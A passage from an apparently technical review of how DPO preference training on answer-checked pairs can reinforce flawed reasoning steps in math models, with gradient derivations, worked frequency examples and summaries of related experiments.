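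The exact numbers depend on the assumptions, but the direction holds as long as the share of correct answers with flawed reasoning rises as success rates fall. ProcessBench shows this pattern across problem sets, and the expert checks by Rao and colleagues suggest it also holds within a single set.

Wang and colleagues found a similar effect when they compared two ways of scoring a model that answers each problem $N$ times. Pass@N counts a problem as solved if any of the $N$ responses has the correct answer, while best-of-N uses only the response that a reward model ranks highest. Flawed positives inflated pass@N far more than best-of-N. The standard recipe selects its winning set much as pass@N scores a problem, because a correct answer is enough and nothing ranks the responses by quality before they become chosen ones.

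This tendency persists as models improve. A current model may solve almost all of GSM8K with sound reasoning, but GSM8K then yields hardly any preference pairs, so developers have to draw the next round of training data from problems the model still gets wrong.

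## What the loss does with a flawed chosen response

The DPO loss is computed the same way for a flawed positive as for any other chosen response. The response affects the model through the gradient of the loss, which sets the direction of each parameter update.

### One weight for the whole response

Let $m = \beta \, [\rho(y_w) - \rho(y_l)]$ be the margin between the two responses, the number inside the sigmoid. The loss on one pair is $-\log \sigma(m)$, and its derivative with respect to $m$ is $-\sigma(-m)$. Let $g(y) = \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)$ be the gradient of a response's log-probability, the direction in which a small change to the parameters makes that response more likely fastest. The reference model stays fixed, so its terms drop out, which leaves

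$$\nabla_\theta \mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\beta \, \sigma(-m) \, \big[ g(y_w) - g(y_l) \big].$$

Each update moves the parameters against this gradient, which pushes the chosen response up and the rejected one down. Rafailov and colleagues point out that the weight $\sigma(-m)$ increases as the model's ordering of the pair gets more wrong. The weight is 0.5 at the start of training, falls to 0.27 when the margin reaches 1, and approaches 1 if the model strongly favours the rejected response.

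The log-probability of a response is the sum of the log-probabilities of its tokens:

$$\log \pi_\theta(y \mid x) = \sum_t \log \pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t}).$$

The same factor $\beta \, \sigma(-m)$ therefore multiplies the term for every token in both responses, and it does not depend on whether a step is valid. If a chosen response cancels the sixes in 16/64, the gradient pushes up the cancellation with the same weight as everything around it. If a rejected response adds 48 and 24 correctly but then copies the total as 27, the gradient pushes down the correct addition as well. Setlur, Garg and colleagues (2024) also describe, in *RL on Incorrect Synthetic Data Scales the Efficiency of LLM Math Reasoning*, how contrasting whole responses makes every step of the correct one more likely, including the wrong steps, and every step of the incorrect one less likely, including the accurate steps.

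Tokens with the same weight can still move by different amounts. The model assigns each candidate token a score and converts the scores into probabilities. The derivative of a token's log-probability with respect to its own score is $1 - p$, where $p$ is the token's current probability. A token with probability 0.99 therefore gets a push of 0.01 times the weight, and one with probability 0.2 gets 0.8 times the weight. Routine text barely moves because its tokens are already likely, but a surprising leap in the argument can move a lot.

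If the chosen and rejected responses begin with the same text, DPO neither encourages nor discourages a flaw in that text, because the two gradient terms for it are identical and cancel. *Surgical Post-Training* splits each response into a shared opening and a differing ending to explain why training on correct responses alone also makes similar wrong ones more likely.

### The missing premise

The gradient seems to support a simple argument that answer-based pairs spread bad reasoning:

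1. Some chosen responses contain a flaw.
2. Training pushes each chosen response up relative to its rejected partner.
3. That push applies to every step of the chosen response, including the flaw.
4. Training therefore makes the flaw more common.

The first three statements are true, but the fourth does not follow from them. The same flaw usually appears in rejected responses too, where training pushes it down. The fourth statement follows only if the flaw is more common in chosen responses than in rejected ones, and if a push on a flaw in one trace carries over to other traces. The second assumption is reasonable, since training would be useless if nothing carried over.

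Training on the contrast between chosen and rejected responses removes a particular error only if that error is more common in the rejected ones. The optimistic argument also omits this condition, since it relies only on wrong answers containing more errors overall.

### Flaw F and shortcut G

Suppose each possible response $y$ has a separate score $s_y$, with $\pi(y)$ proportional to $e^{s_y}$. The derivative of $\log \pi(y_w)$ with respect to $s_y$ is $1 - \pi(y)$ if $y$ is the chosen response and $-\pi(y)$ otherwise. The derivative for the rejected response has the same form, so the $\pi(y)$ terms cancel in the difference. Each pair therefore raises the score of its chosen response by an amount proportional to $\beta \, \sigma(-m)$, lowers the score of its rejected response by the same amount, and leaves all other scores unchanged.

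At the start of training $\sigma(-m)$ is one half for every pair. If a flaw appears in a fraction $f_w$ of the chosen responses and $f_l$ of the rejected ones, the average push on the responses that contain it is

$$\frac{\beta}{2} \, (f_w - f_l).$$

Pan, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *What Matters in Data for DPO?*, prove a closely related result for single responses. An update makes a response more likely if that response wins its comparisons more often than the current model predicts. The untrained model predicts a win rate of one half, so at first a response becomes more likely if it wins more than half of its pairs. *Understanding the Impact of Sampling Quality in Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) derives the same condition.

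Suppose a model writes 100 responses to a problem, 50 with the correct answer and 50 with a wrong one. Some contain a flaw F, others take an invalid shortcut G, and none contains both.

| | Correct (chosen) | Wrong (rejected) | $f_w - f_l$ | Direction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flaw F | 10 of 50 | 20 of 50 | 0.2 − 0.4 = −0.2 | Down |
| Shortcut G | 15 of 50 | 5 of 50 | 0.3 − 0.1 = +0.2 | Up |

Both flaws produce flawed positives, and F appears in a fifth of the chosen responses. Training still discourages F, because F appears twice as often in the rejected responses. It encourages G, which is equally invalid but usually leads to the right answer.

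The rule can also be written in terms of success rates. Let $p$ be the model's accuracy on the problem, $\phi$ the fraction of all responses with the flaw, and $q$ the accuracy of those responses. Then

$$f_w - f_l = \frac{\phi \, (q - p)}{p \, (1 - p)}.$$

The sign depends only on whether $q$ exceeds $p$. Responses with F are right a third of the time and those with G three-quarters of the time, compared with an overall accuracy of one half. So outcome labels reinforce a flaw when responses containing it are right more often than the model's other attempts at the same problem, and discourage it when they are right less often.

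That comparison makes hard problems risky. A blind guess among four options is right 25% of the time. If the model solves a problem 60% of the time, training pushes guessing down. But if a problem has a tempting trap, the model gets it right only 10% of the time, and 30% of its responses are guesses, then guesses make up 75% of the correct responses and 25% of the wrong ones, and training pushes guessing up strongly.

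The rule also suggests which flawed positives should persist. A slip that cannot affect the answer leaves accuracy roughly unchanged, so training barely reinforces or suppresses it. Cancelling digits in a fraction nearly always gives a wrong value, so training should suppress it. Assuming that the largest triangle is equilateral, or that a pattern continues after three cases, is more like shortcut G, because writers of competition problems favor symmetric figures and regular patterns.

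In *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs*, Wen, Liu and colleagues (2025) analyse GRPO, a reinforcement learning algorithm that compares each response's reward with the average for a group of responses to the same prompt. They explicitly assume the missing premise, that sound reasoning reaches the correct answer more often than unsound reasoning does, and prove that updates then favour sound reasoning on average.

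That assumption is plausible for unsound reasoning as a whole, but the theorem does not rule out particular shortcuts becoming more common. Suppose that the 25 correct responses without F or G are sound, and that every wrong response contains some error. Sound reasoning then reaches the right answer every time and unsound reasoning only 25 times in 75, so the assumption holds easily. Sound reasoning becomes more common, as the theorem predicts, but so does G. F becomes rarer, as do the errors in the other 25 wrong responses.

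### Where the calculation simplifies

Real responses share the model's parameters, so raising the probability of one also changes the probabilities of others, sometimes in unwanted directions. *Why DPO is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It* (2025) gives a small example with a single-parameter model and three responses whose true rewards are 1, 2 and 0. In this model, raising the probability of the first response necessarily lowers that of the second, which is the best. When the data contained 50 comparisons between the first and third responses and only 5 of each other kind, DPO gave the best response a probability of 21% and the first response 47%. With 10 comparisons of each kind, the best response got 48%. The number of pairs a response appears in can therefore change the outcome, which matters because the standard recipe may reuse one lucky response in many pairs.

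The formula also describes only the first update. As F becomes rarer, the margin $m$ falls on pairs whose chosen response contains F, so the weight $\sigma(-m)$ on those pairs grows. Training then pushes those responses up harder, which weakens the overall push against F. The push in favour of G also weakens, because pairs whose chosen response contains G soon have large margins and small weights.

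### The added likelihood term

The standard recipe's likelihood term contributes $(\alpha / |y_w|) \, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_w \mid x)$ to each update. The term does not include the rejected responses, so it subtracts nothing for their flaws. It pushes F upward in proportion to 0.2 and G in proportion to 0.3.

Probabilities still have to add up to 1, so raising the probability of one chosen response can lower that of another. Training on the likelihood term alone would teach the model to reproduce the chosen responses in the proportions in which they occur. F would fall from 30% of all responses to 20%, and G would rise from 20% to 30%. The DPO term can push F below 20%, but from that point the likelihood term pushes it back up, which helps preserve the flaw.

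How much this matters depends on whether the loss divides the likelihood term by the length of the response. *Rethinking DPO* (Cho, Oh and colleagues, 2025) does not divide it, and gives the combined weight on the chosen response as $\beta \, \sigma(-m) + \alpha$. With the common settings $\beta = 0.1$ and $\alpha = 1$, the likelihood part is at least ten times as large as the DPO part. Pang and colleagues do divide by length, so the likelihood weight for a 200-token response is 0.005, compared with a DPO weight of 0.05 at the start of training. The likelihood weight becomes the larger of the two only when the margin $m$ passes about 2.9. In the recipe as they wrote it, the DPO term therefore dominates early on, and the likelihood term matters more later.

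### When the chosen response becomes less likely

So far, "pushed up" has meant relative to other responses. The chosen response's own probability can still fall, which Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024) named likelihood displacement in *Unintentional Unalignment*. They call it benign if the probability goes to responses that are just as good, and catastrophic if it goes to much worse ones. In one experiment, they trained a 1-billion-parameter model to answer "No" rather than "Never" to a single prompt. The probability of "No" fell from 0.85 to 0.01, while the probability of "Yes" rose sharply.

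Their theory attributes displacement to similarity between the model's internal representations of the two responses. Correct and incorrect solutions to the same problem tend to be very similar, since they restate the same quantities and often use the same method for several lines. *ChainPrune* (2026), which studies how to shorten reasoning traces, notes that margin-based losses often move the chosen and rejected log-probabilities up or down together.

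With answer labels, the right answer always beats the wrong one. According to *Future Policy Approximation for Offline Reinforcement Learning in LLM Reasoning* (2025), DPO can match such labels exactly only by giving the rejected response probability zero, however large $\beta$ is. Much of the text that DPO penalises as a result also appears in correct solutions.

In *Stable Preference Optimization* (2025), the log-probability of the chosen response rises slowly before falling, while that of the rejected response falls throughout. A calculation based on the first update would miss this reversal. Once a decline starts, it tends to continue. *Displacement-Resistant Extensions of DPO with Nonconvex f-Divergences* (2026) reports that 99.63% of the chosen responses that became less likely in the first pass through the data became even less likely in each of the next three.

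*Sharpness-Aware Minimization in Logit Space Efficiently Enhances Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) traces the problem to the updates that push rejected responses down. Pushing down a response that the model already considers unlikely also takes probability from many other responses and concentrates it on the model's most likely response. *Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning* (2025) argues that this effect is weaker for pairs sampled from the model itself, because their rejected responses start out less unlikely. Sampling from the model does not remove the effect, however, since the standard recipe uses such pairs and Pang and colleagues still saw the chosen responses become less likely under plain DPO.

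Displacement makes the effect on flawed reasoning harder to predict. A chosen trace that uses shortcut G can become less likely while differently worded traces with the same shortcut become more likely. Razin and colleagues would probably count that as benign, since the new traces are as good as the old one, but the flaw remains. The probability could also go to sound solutions, or to errors that appear in neither the chosen nor the rejected responses, about which the pairs contain no information.

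### Whether chosen or rejected responses matter more

In the first update, the chosen and rejected sides count equally. Researchers disagree about which side matters more over a whole training run, and the answer affects what happens to flaws. If the chosen side has weight $A$ and the rejected side has weight $B$, the push on F is proportional to $0.2A - 0.4B$ and the push on G to $0.3A - 0.1B$. F therefore rises if $A > 2B$, and G falls if $B > 3A$.

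Pan and colleagues make the main case that the quality of the chosen response matters more than that of the rejected one. They used a reward model to rank five responses to each prompt, then trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on different pairs of them. On one dataset, they kept the worst response as the rejected one and improved the chosen response from low quality to the best available. This raised the score on AlpacaEval 2, a test of general chat quality, from 25.8 to 36.5. When they kept the best response as the chosen one and varied the rejected response, scores stayed between 33.6 and 36.5.

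The result is convincing for chat but is weak evidence about mathematics. GSM8K scores ranged from 78.6% to 80.4% when the chosen response varied and from 79.0% to 80.8% when the rejected one did, so neither mattered much. The training data were also general prompts ranked for overall quality, with no answer labels.

Cho and colleagues argue that the rejected response matters more, because the loss becomes steeper without limit as that response's probability approaches zero. Their argument is about which response's probability changes most, while Pan and colleagues ask which response's quality affects the finished model, so both could be right.

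Experiments on reasoning give some evidence that the rejected response matters, though the differences are small. Lee and colleagues built pairs from 3,500 mathematics problems in all four combinations of right and wrong answers, and trained an 8-billion-parameter model on each. On science and engineering questions outside the training domain, the model scored 57.3% and 57.1% when the rejected response was wrong, and 56.7% and 56.6% when it was right. On mathematics, all four combinations raised the model's score from about 71.1% to between 71.9% and 73.0%, including the one that chose wrong answers over right ones.

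That last result is hard to explain with any account based only on answer labels, including the frequency rule, because reversing the labels reverses the sign of $f_w - f_l$ for every flaw. Some of DPO's benefit must come from other differences between the responses, or from training on such traces at all. The rule still predicts whether training pushes a flaw's probability up or down, but the effect on accuracy may be modest.

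For a stronger result from reinforcement learning, Zhu, Xia and colleagues (2025), in *The Surprising Effectiveness of Negative Reinforcement in LLM Reasoning*, trained models only to avoid their incorrect responses. This often worked as well as or better than training on both correct and incorrect responses. Training only on correct responses improved accuracy on a single attempt but made the model's solutions less varied, so the model solved fewer problems when given many attempts. Their algorithm samples new responses throughout training, so the result may not hold for DPO on a fixed set of pairs.

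The most useful attempt to settle the matter is Wang, Wang and colleagues' *Understanding Negative Learning in Large Language Model Fine-tuning* (2025), which separates the chosen and rejected halves of the DPO gradient. They collected responses from a fully trained model, then measured whether each half of the update moved earlier checkpoints towards those responses. For prompts like those in the training data, the chosen half accounted for most of this movement. For a related but different set of prompts, the chosen half contributed more at first, but later the rejected half moved the model towards its final responses and the chosen half moved it away.

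This pattern would explain much of the disagreement, since the answer depends on when and on which prompts one measures. It comes from small models trained on general chat data, so applying it to reasoning is a guess. If it holds there, flaws in chosen responses would matter most on problems that resemble the training set, and the rejected responses would do more to shape reasoning elsewhere. The evidence doesn't establish that either side outweighs the other by a factor of two or three on reasoning data, so equal weights remain a sensible starting assumption for F and G.

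### Shortcut G over repeated rounds

Repeated rounds give a small advantage time to grow. Pan and colleagues derived the policy that DPO would reach if it minimised its loss completely, assuming that chosen and rejected responses are drawn independently:

$$\pi_{\text{DPO}}(y) \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}(y) \left( \frac{\pi_w(y)}{\pi_l(y)} \right)^{1/\beta},$$

where $\pi_w(y)$ and $\pi_l(y)$ are the frequencies of $y$ among chosen and rejected responses. In the standard recipe the reference is the previous round's model, so the formula applies afresh in each round. Group the responses by method and treat each method as one option. The ratio of frequencies for a method with accuracy $q$ is $q/(1-q)$ times a factor that is the same for all methods. Each round therefore multiplies the method's share by $(q/(1-q))^{1/\beta}$, before the shares are rescaled to add up to 1.

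The ratio $q/(1-q)$ is 3 for G and one half for F. It is 1 for the 50 responses with neither flaw, since 25 of them were right. If $\beta = 1$, the largest value Pang and colleagues tried, and each method's accuracy stays constant, the shares change as follows.

| | Accuracy | Flaw F | Shortcut G | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 50% | 30% | 20% | 50% |
| Round 1 | 60% | 12% | 48% | 40% |
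| Round 2 | 68% | 3% | 76% | 21% |
| Round 3 | 73% | 1% | 91% | 8% |
| Round 4 | 74% | 0.1% | 97% | 3% |

Accuracy rises quickly and then levels off near 75%, the success rate of the shortcut. Anyone tracking only final answers would see accuracy improve steadily for four rounds, even as nearly all the correct responses came to rely on invalid reasoning. The speed of these changes is artificial. At $\beta = 0.1$ the formula would multiply G's share by about 59,000 in one round, but real training stops long before it reaches the loss's minimum.

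The outcome changes if the model also has a more reliable method. Suppose 26 of the same 50 responses use a sound method and 24 of those are right, while one of the other 24 is right. The starting totals are the same, and the first update still pushes G up. But the sound method's value of 12 is higher than G's 3, so G's share falls to 15% after one round, 5% after two and 1% after three.

Over many rounds, answer-based training favours whichever available method most reliably reaches the correct answer, whether or not the method is sound. In the first case, the model had an approach that could produce correct solutions, but it carried out that approach successfully only half the time, and the shortcut reached the correct answer more often. Training favours sound reasoning when the model can already carry it out more reliably than its shortcuts.

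Training would entrench a shortcut that always gives the right answer on a problem. Once every response uses the shortcut, every answer is correct, so the problem yields no more pairs and no longer changes the method. The weakness would appear only on problems where the shortcut fails.

A model's success on training problems can be a poor guide to the method it will use elsewhere, as a reinforcement learning experiment shows. In *Not All Reasoning Generalizes*, Pang and Wang (2026) rewarded a 7-billion-parameter model for finding inputs that produce a given output from a string function. On problems as hard as those in training, the model was about 90% accurate and worked backwards through the function in 85% of its responses. On three of four harder sets, it worked backwards less than half the time and often tried whole inputs one after another until it ran out of space. Its accuracy on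 the hardest set was 6%.

Trying every input is inefficient but valid, so these failures are not flawed positives. When Pang and Wang mixed in problems with exactly one solution, the model worked backwards almost twice as often on the harder sets and scored much better on them, although its accuracy at the training difficulty hardly changed.

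## Whether answer-selected pairs spread flawed steps in practice

Whether a flaw spreads depends on how often it leads to the right answer and how much training on one response affects others. The loss formula determines neither, so the question has to be settled by experiment. To answer it directly, researchers need to grade the trained model's reasoning, but most have graded its final answers instead.

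### Bad steps inserted into correct solutions

Setlur and colleagues ran the most direct early test in 2024, using models of 7 billion parameters. They fine-tuned one model on solutions that GPT-4 and Gemini 1.5 Pro had written for new problems in the style of GSM8K and MATH. That model then wrote its own solutions, and they trained another model on the ones with correct answers. Both stages used supervised fine-tuning, without rejected responses.

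The self-written solutions helped about as much as doubling the number of problems would have. But when Setlur and colleagues kept the problems the same and increased the number of correct solutions from 10,000 to 50,000, the error rate levelled off, and on GSM8K it could even rise. They suspected that some solutions with correct answers contained bad steps, so they added more such steps on purpose. To find them, they had the model continue several times from each step in wrong solutions and picked steps after which it usually failed. They then inserted these steps at random points in correct solutions and left the final answers unchanged.

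A model trained on the altered solutions had lower measured accuracy than the model that had written the originals. It also often produced more steps like the inserted ones, but that finding comes from reading sample outputs without counting, so the experiment did not measure how common flawed steps were.

Setlur and colleagues explain the damage as causal confusion, a known problem in training by imitation. In the standard example, a driving model that can see the dashboard's brake light learns to brake when it is on. Similarly, when a bad step comes just before a good one in a training solution, the model can learn to treat the bad step as a reason for the good one. On a new problem, it then writes the bad step, but the good one does not follow.

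The inserted steps differ from many natural flaws, and one of the altered solutions contains an example of each. In the problem, Karen's bag weighs 8 pounds, twice as much as Kevin's empty briefcase, and the full briefcase weighs twice as much as the bag. The solution correctly finds that the empty briefcase weighs 4 pounds, then adds that "Keven is 2 pounds", which it never uses. Random insertion produces errors like this one, which could be deleted without affecting the rest of the solution. The solution also gives the weight of the full briefcase as 8 + 4 = 12 pounds, when it is 16. The final answer depends on that 12, and is correct only because the contents happen to weigh 12 pounds.

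The drop in accuracy also has simpler explanations. Inserting a sentence at random breaks the flow of a solution, and training on disjointed text might hurt accuracy even if every sentence were true. A control with true but irrelevant sentences in the same places would test this. Setlur and colleagues also selected steps by what happened after them, not by whether they were valid, so some of the inserted steps may have been true statements that tended to lead the model to wrong answers. Repetition could explain the levelling-off that prompted the experiment, because 50,000 solutions to 8,000 problems contain a lot of it, and a model can overfit to it without any bad steps.

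### DPO on arbitrary pairs

In the same study, Setlur and colleagues also tried standard DPO, using the stronger models' solution as the chosen response and a wrong solution from their fine-tuned model as the rejected one. The resulting model was no more accurate than the fine-tuned model, and its accuracy fell as they trained on more problems. Tuning $\beta$ did not fully prevent the decline.

Their explanation is that two unrelated solutions differ in many places, mostly in ways that have nothing to do with why one answer was right, and DPO reinforces all of these differences. To support this, they measured step value, the probability that the model reaches the right answer when it continues from a given step. Standard DPO raised step value only at irrelevant steps, while training on pairs built around individual steps raised it at every step and also improved accuracy.

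The comparison makes flawed chosen responses an unlikely cause of the failure. As Setlur and colleagues define the two methods, both use the same chosen solutions, but the step-based method cuts off each rejected solution at the first step from which the model could not recover. Any flaws in the chosen solutions were therefore present in both cases, yet the step-based method worked. The step-based pairs also had the same mismatch between GPT-4's style and a small model's, so DPO learning to tell the styles apart instead of learning mathematics cannot fully explain the failure.

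Pang and colleagues similarly found that plain DPO barely changed their model's MATH score and that adding the likelihood term solved the problem. That term directly reinforces the chosen traces, so it should have made the problem worse if flaws in those traces had been holding accuracy back. Arbitrary pairs therefore seem to have failed mostly because of a weakness in plain DPO, possibly caused by likelihood displacement.

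### All four combinations of right and wrong

Lee and colleagues tested the effect of the outcome label itself by training an 8-billion-parameter model on preference pairs with all four combinations of right and wrong answers. Every set of pairs used the same problems, and a single 4-billion-parameter Nemotron model generated all the solutions.

All four sets of preference pairs raised the mathematics score from about 71.1%, even the set with wrong answers chosen over right ones. The usual arrangement, with right answers chosen over wrong ones, raised it most, to 73.0%, and pairs with one wrong answer chosen over another raised it least, to 71.9%. The order was slightly different on science and engineering questions.

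| Chosen answer | Rejected answer | Science and engineering score |
|---|---|---|
| Right | Wrong | 57.26% |
| Wrong | Wrong | 57.09% |
| Right | Right | 56.72% |
| Wrong | Right | 56.63% |

Averaged over these four results, scores were 0.50 points higher when the rejected answer was wrong than when it was right, and 0.13 points higher when the chosen answer was right than when it was wrong. Lee and colleagues take this as a hint that learning to avoid bad reasoning transfers better than learning to imitate good reasoning. The differences are very small, however. In most of the benchmarks, the model answered each question only once, and on a 500-problem set with 91% accuracy, chance alone moves the score by about 1.3 points. Averaging over several benchmarks reduces that noise but does not remove it.

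Lee and colleagues conclude that outcome correctness contributes to the gain but does not dominate it. Their figures support the first claim better than the second. Preferring right answers over wrong ones gained about 1.9 points in mathematics, while preferring one wrong answer over another gained about 0.8, so more than half of the best gain disappeared when both answers were wrong.

The gain from reversed labels still needs an explanation, because reversing every label should also reverse the effect of a small update. The choice of checkpoint may explain it. Lee and colleagues kept the best-performing version of each model from just before training converged, and picking the best of several noisy scores raises all four results relative to the untrained model. Another possible explanation is that DPO tends to concentrate probability on the model's most likely responses, however the pairs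 are labeled. The tests sampled answers with some randomness, so a more concentrated model could score higher without learning any new mathematics. This experiment provides no direct evidence for either explanation.

### Wrong answers as chosen responses

*Varying Shades of Wrong* (2024) also finds value in wrong answers. It built pairs in which both answers were wrong and chose the less wrong one, using a prompted model either to compare them or to grade their correctness from 0 to 5. The paper reports that training on these pairs improved performance on a knowledge puzzle and on writing biographies. An outcome label marks both responses wrong, so the useful information has to come from the model's judgments.

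*The Challenge of Teaching Reasoning to LLMs Without RL or Distillation* (2025) compared supervised training on 50 solutions with correct answers and on 50 with wrong ones, and found that both sets brought out a base model's reasoning to a similar extent. *Shape of Thought* (2025) offers an explanation by treating every trace as a mixture of correct and incorrect steps, so a trace with one fatal error can still contain a dozen good steps to learn from. This explains supervised training well, but reversed preference pairs less well, because DPO pushes down the good steps in the rejected response, which has the right answer and so normally contains at least as many good steps as the preferred one.

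### Pairs selected by the quality of their steps

Lee and colleagues then looked for the properties of a pair that do help. They first kept the rejected responses the same, all from the 3-billion-parameter model s1-3B, and took the chosen responses from progressively stronger models. Pairs from s1-7B and s1-3B, with no answer check, worked about as well as answer-checked pairs written by DeepSeek-R1. Supervised training on the s1-7B solutions alone made the model worse, so the benefit came from the contrast between chosen and rejected responses. Using stronger models for the chosen responses barely changed the mathematics scores but steadily improved science and coding.

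A judge model, GPT-OSS-120b, then rated each trace from 1 to 5 on five qualities. One of them, step coherence, is close to step validity, because the judge deducts points for unjustified leaps, unexplained numbers and invalid transformations. The average gap in step coherence between chosen and rejected responses grew from 0.96 when s1-7B generated the chosen responses to 2.08 when a 49-billion-parameter Nemotron model did. The gaps in the other four qualities grew too, so this comparison cannot isolate the effect of any one quality.

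In a finer test, Lee and colleagues took 16,500 pairs from s1-32B and s1-3B and trained only on those with the largest gap in one quality between the two responses. Selecting by step coherence was the most consistently effective. Training on 5,000 selected pairs brought the model within 0.65 points of the 60% it scored on hard mathematics with the full set, whichever quality they selected by.

This is evidence that the steps carry useful information, but it does not isolate the effect of step validity. Of the top 1,000 pairs selected for step coherence, 87.1% were also selected for strategy coherence, which concerns the overall plan. Pairs with a large gap in step coherence probably also tend to have a right chosen answer and a wrong rejected one, because the 3-billion-parameter model's least coherent traces are unlikely to reach the right answer. Selecting by steps may therefore have also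 favored pairs whose final answers differ in correctness. Returns also diminish quickly in this setting, so a random 5,000 pairs might have done nearly as well.

### Why this does not clear flawed positives

The experiment with four combinations was too insensitive to show whether right answers with a few bad steps are harmless as chosen responses. Even deliberately preferring wrong answers to right ones, a far cruder mistake than letting some flawed positives through, did no visible harm. The training was also very gentle, with a learning rate one-twentieth of the one Setlur and colleagues used for their step-based DPO.

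Lee and colleagues also measured only accuracy, which can stay high even when the reasoning is invalid. *Correct Answers, Invalid Traces* (2026) showed this on grade-school problems in a fixed format that a program could check step by step. Models trained on traces swapped between unrelated problems never wrote a valid trace, yet they correctly answered 82% of problems like those in training. In another version, randomly shuffling 10% of the tokens in the training traces barely reduced accuracy, and again no generated trace was valid. Even models trained on clean traces gave invalid reasoning for 31.6% of their correct answers on the hardest problems.

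Those experiments used supervised training, as did a question-answering comparison in *Interpretable Traces, Unexpected Outcomes* (2025), which comes close to varying the flawed share from 0% to 100%. Small Llama and Qwen models learned from either correct or incorrect intermediate traces, always with the correct final answer. Incorrect traces led to strong final answers but poor intermediate ones. Their effect on final accuracy was inconsistent, so accuracy alone would not show whether they were harmful. In one set of results, incorrect traces lowered both trace quality and final accuracy, but *Stop Anthropomorphizing Intermediate Tokens as Reasoning/Thinking Traces!* (2025), describing the same line of work, reports that models trained on incorrect traces outperformed the others.

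DPO can also make a model worse at noticing its own mistakes. *Forward versus Backward* (2026) asked models to check their finished solutions. Before training, the model flagged 67.8% of its errors. After DPO on solution pairs, it was more accurate but flagged only 44.7%. These figures measure self-checking, not the flawed share, but a model that notices fewer errors will presumably leave more uncorrected.

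### Studies that graded the reasoning

In studies that tracked reasoning during answer-only training, the share of flawed reasoning mostly stayed level, although it fell in one KTO experiment. The clearest case is a reinforcement learning experiment in *FAPO* (2025), where Ding, Zhang and colleagues rewarded a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model for correct final answers and used a larger model, Qwen3-32B, to look for flaws. Accuracy rose steadily, while the flawed share stayed at around 30%.

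If the share of correct responses with flawed reasoning stays constant while accuracy rises, the number of flawed positives still grows. For example, if accuracy rises from 40% to 60% and the flawed share stays at 30%, flawed positives rise from 12 to 18 per 100 responses, and sound solutions from 28 to 42. We would expect this if training made every correct response more likely by the same factor, whether or not its reasoning was sound. The share could also stay constant if reasoning improved on familiar problems while newly solved, harder problems brought in more flaws.

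Ding and colleagues then tried penalising flawed positives as heavily as wrong answers. Accuracy on AIME 2024 rose more slowly at first but ended up clearly higher. Their final method gives a sound solution a reward of 1, a flawed positive 0 and a wrong answer −1. It substantially lowered the share of flawed positives and raised accuracy on two years of AIME and a set of graduate-level science questions. They trained the detector that applied the penalty on Qwen3-32B's judgments and used the same model to measure the result, which could exaggerate the improvement, but a manual check also found fewer flaws.

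This is the best evidence that rewarding flawed positives does harm, because the training problems and the basic algorithm stayed the same. It does not show how much harm they do in preference pairs, because the algorithm samples new responses throughout training and also penalizes flawed ones. Once most responses to a problem are correct, a reward of 0 falls below the group average, so training makes the flawed responses less likely instead of just leaving them unrewarded.

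Zhang (2026), in *Reliable Self-Improvement Training by Verifying Reasoning, Not Just Answers*, found a similar pattern in supervised self-training on GSM8K. A 4-billion-parameter model trained for five rounds on its own solutions, filtered either by final answer alone or by final answer plus simple automatic checks of the arithmetic and the consistency of quantities. With the answer-only filter, accuracy rose from 80.5% to 86.6% and then fell to 85.8%, while the share of solutions with correct answers that also passed the checks stayed flat or declined. With the stricter filter, that share rose and accuracy reached 91.0%.

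The checks are a weak measure of sound reasoning. They rejected about 34% of correct-answer solutions, whereas human experts found flaws in only 3.5% of the correct-answer GSM8K solutions in ProcessBench. The models differ, but many of these rejections were probably false alarms. A model trained on solutions that pass certain checks also, unsurprisingly, learns to pass them more often. Zhang tried DPO too, pairing sound solutions with flawed ones that had the same correct answer and preferring the sound ones. The final loss was 0.684, compared with 0.693 for an untrained model, so the model learned very little from those pairs.

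*Sequent-Prover* (Ganguly, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reports a stronger result for preference training. Its models translate a problem into formal logic and call a solver, a program that determines whether a set of statements can all be true together. The chosen traces reached the right answer with substantial support from the solver, while the rejected ones included failures and traces that reached the right answer with weak support. Compared with supervised training alone, DPO raised the rate of correct answers with proper solver support by 3.6 to 5.0 points across three model sizes, but accuracy rose by only 0.5 or 0.6 points, so measuring accuracy alone would have missed most of the effect. The study did not train a model on ordinary right-over-wrong pairs for comparison, so the gain does not show what answer-only selection would have done.

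### The missing experiment

As of December 2026, no published study appears to vary the share of chosen responses that are flawed in preference pairs while keeping everything else the same, though several come close.

Rao and colleagues varied the number of samples per problem. This indirectly changes the share of flawed responses, since responses that take more attempts to find are more often flawed. An 8-billion-parameter Llama model averaged 17.9% on five mathematics benchmarks before training. Training on pairs from two samples per problem raised this to 21.7%. Sixteen samples per problem gave three times as many pairs, but training on them raised the average to only 20.7%. Rao and colleagues, who measured only accuracy, attribute the smaller gain to lucky guesses. But heavier sampling also brings in harder problems and responses that the model would rarely write, and either could reduce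 the gain.

*Learning from Saturated Data* (2026) still preferred responses with right answers over those with wrong ones, but changed how pairs were selected. With random pairs, accuracy stopped improving halfway through training, even though the margin between chosen and rejected responses kept growing. With pairs selected using the model's scores of its own responses, accuracy kept improving until three-quarters of the way through. Better-chosen pairs clearly helped, but there is no count of flawed positives in either set, so we cannot tell whether the benefit came from sounder reasoning.

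Two studies control the amount of error directly, but neither uses preference training. *Can Large Reasoning Models Improve Accuracy on Mathematical Tasks Using Flawed Thinking?* (2025) uses reinforcement learning and sets the fraction of training examples that begin with a planted error. It aims to teach recovery, so a model can earn the reward by correcting the error, whereas a flawed positive leaves its error uncorrected. *How Does Unfaithful Reasoning Emerge from Autoregressive Training?* (2026) trained models on synthetic expressions with controlled levels of noise. Noise level and training length appeared to determine whether a model followed only its written intermediate step or also drew on the original question. If the same holds for preference training, a test at one share of flawed positives and one training length could be misleading.

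The missing experiment would start from problems for which a model has written sound solutions, solutions that reach the right answer through flawed reasoning, and solutions with wrong answers. Each problem would keep the same rejected response in every version of the data, while the chosen responses would vary so that none, a quarter or half of them had flawed reasoning. Matching the chosen responses for length and likelihood would rule out those differences as explanations for the results. Experts who did not know which model was which would then grade the reasoning on new problems. The training runs would be cheap by current standards, and most of the expense would be in the expert grading, both to build the datasets and to judge the results.

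## Exact answer matching and learned outcome models as labellers

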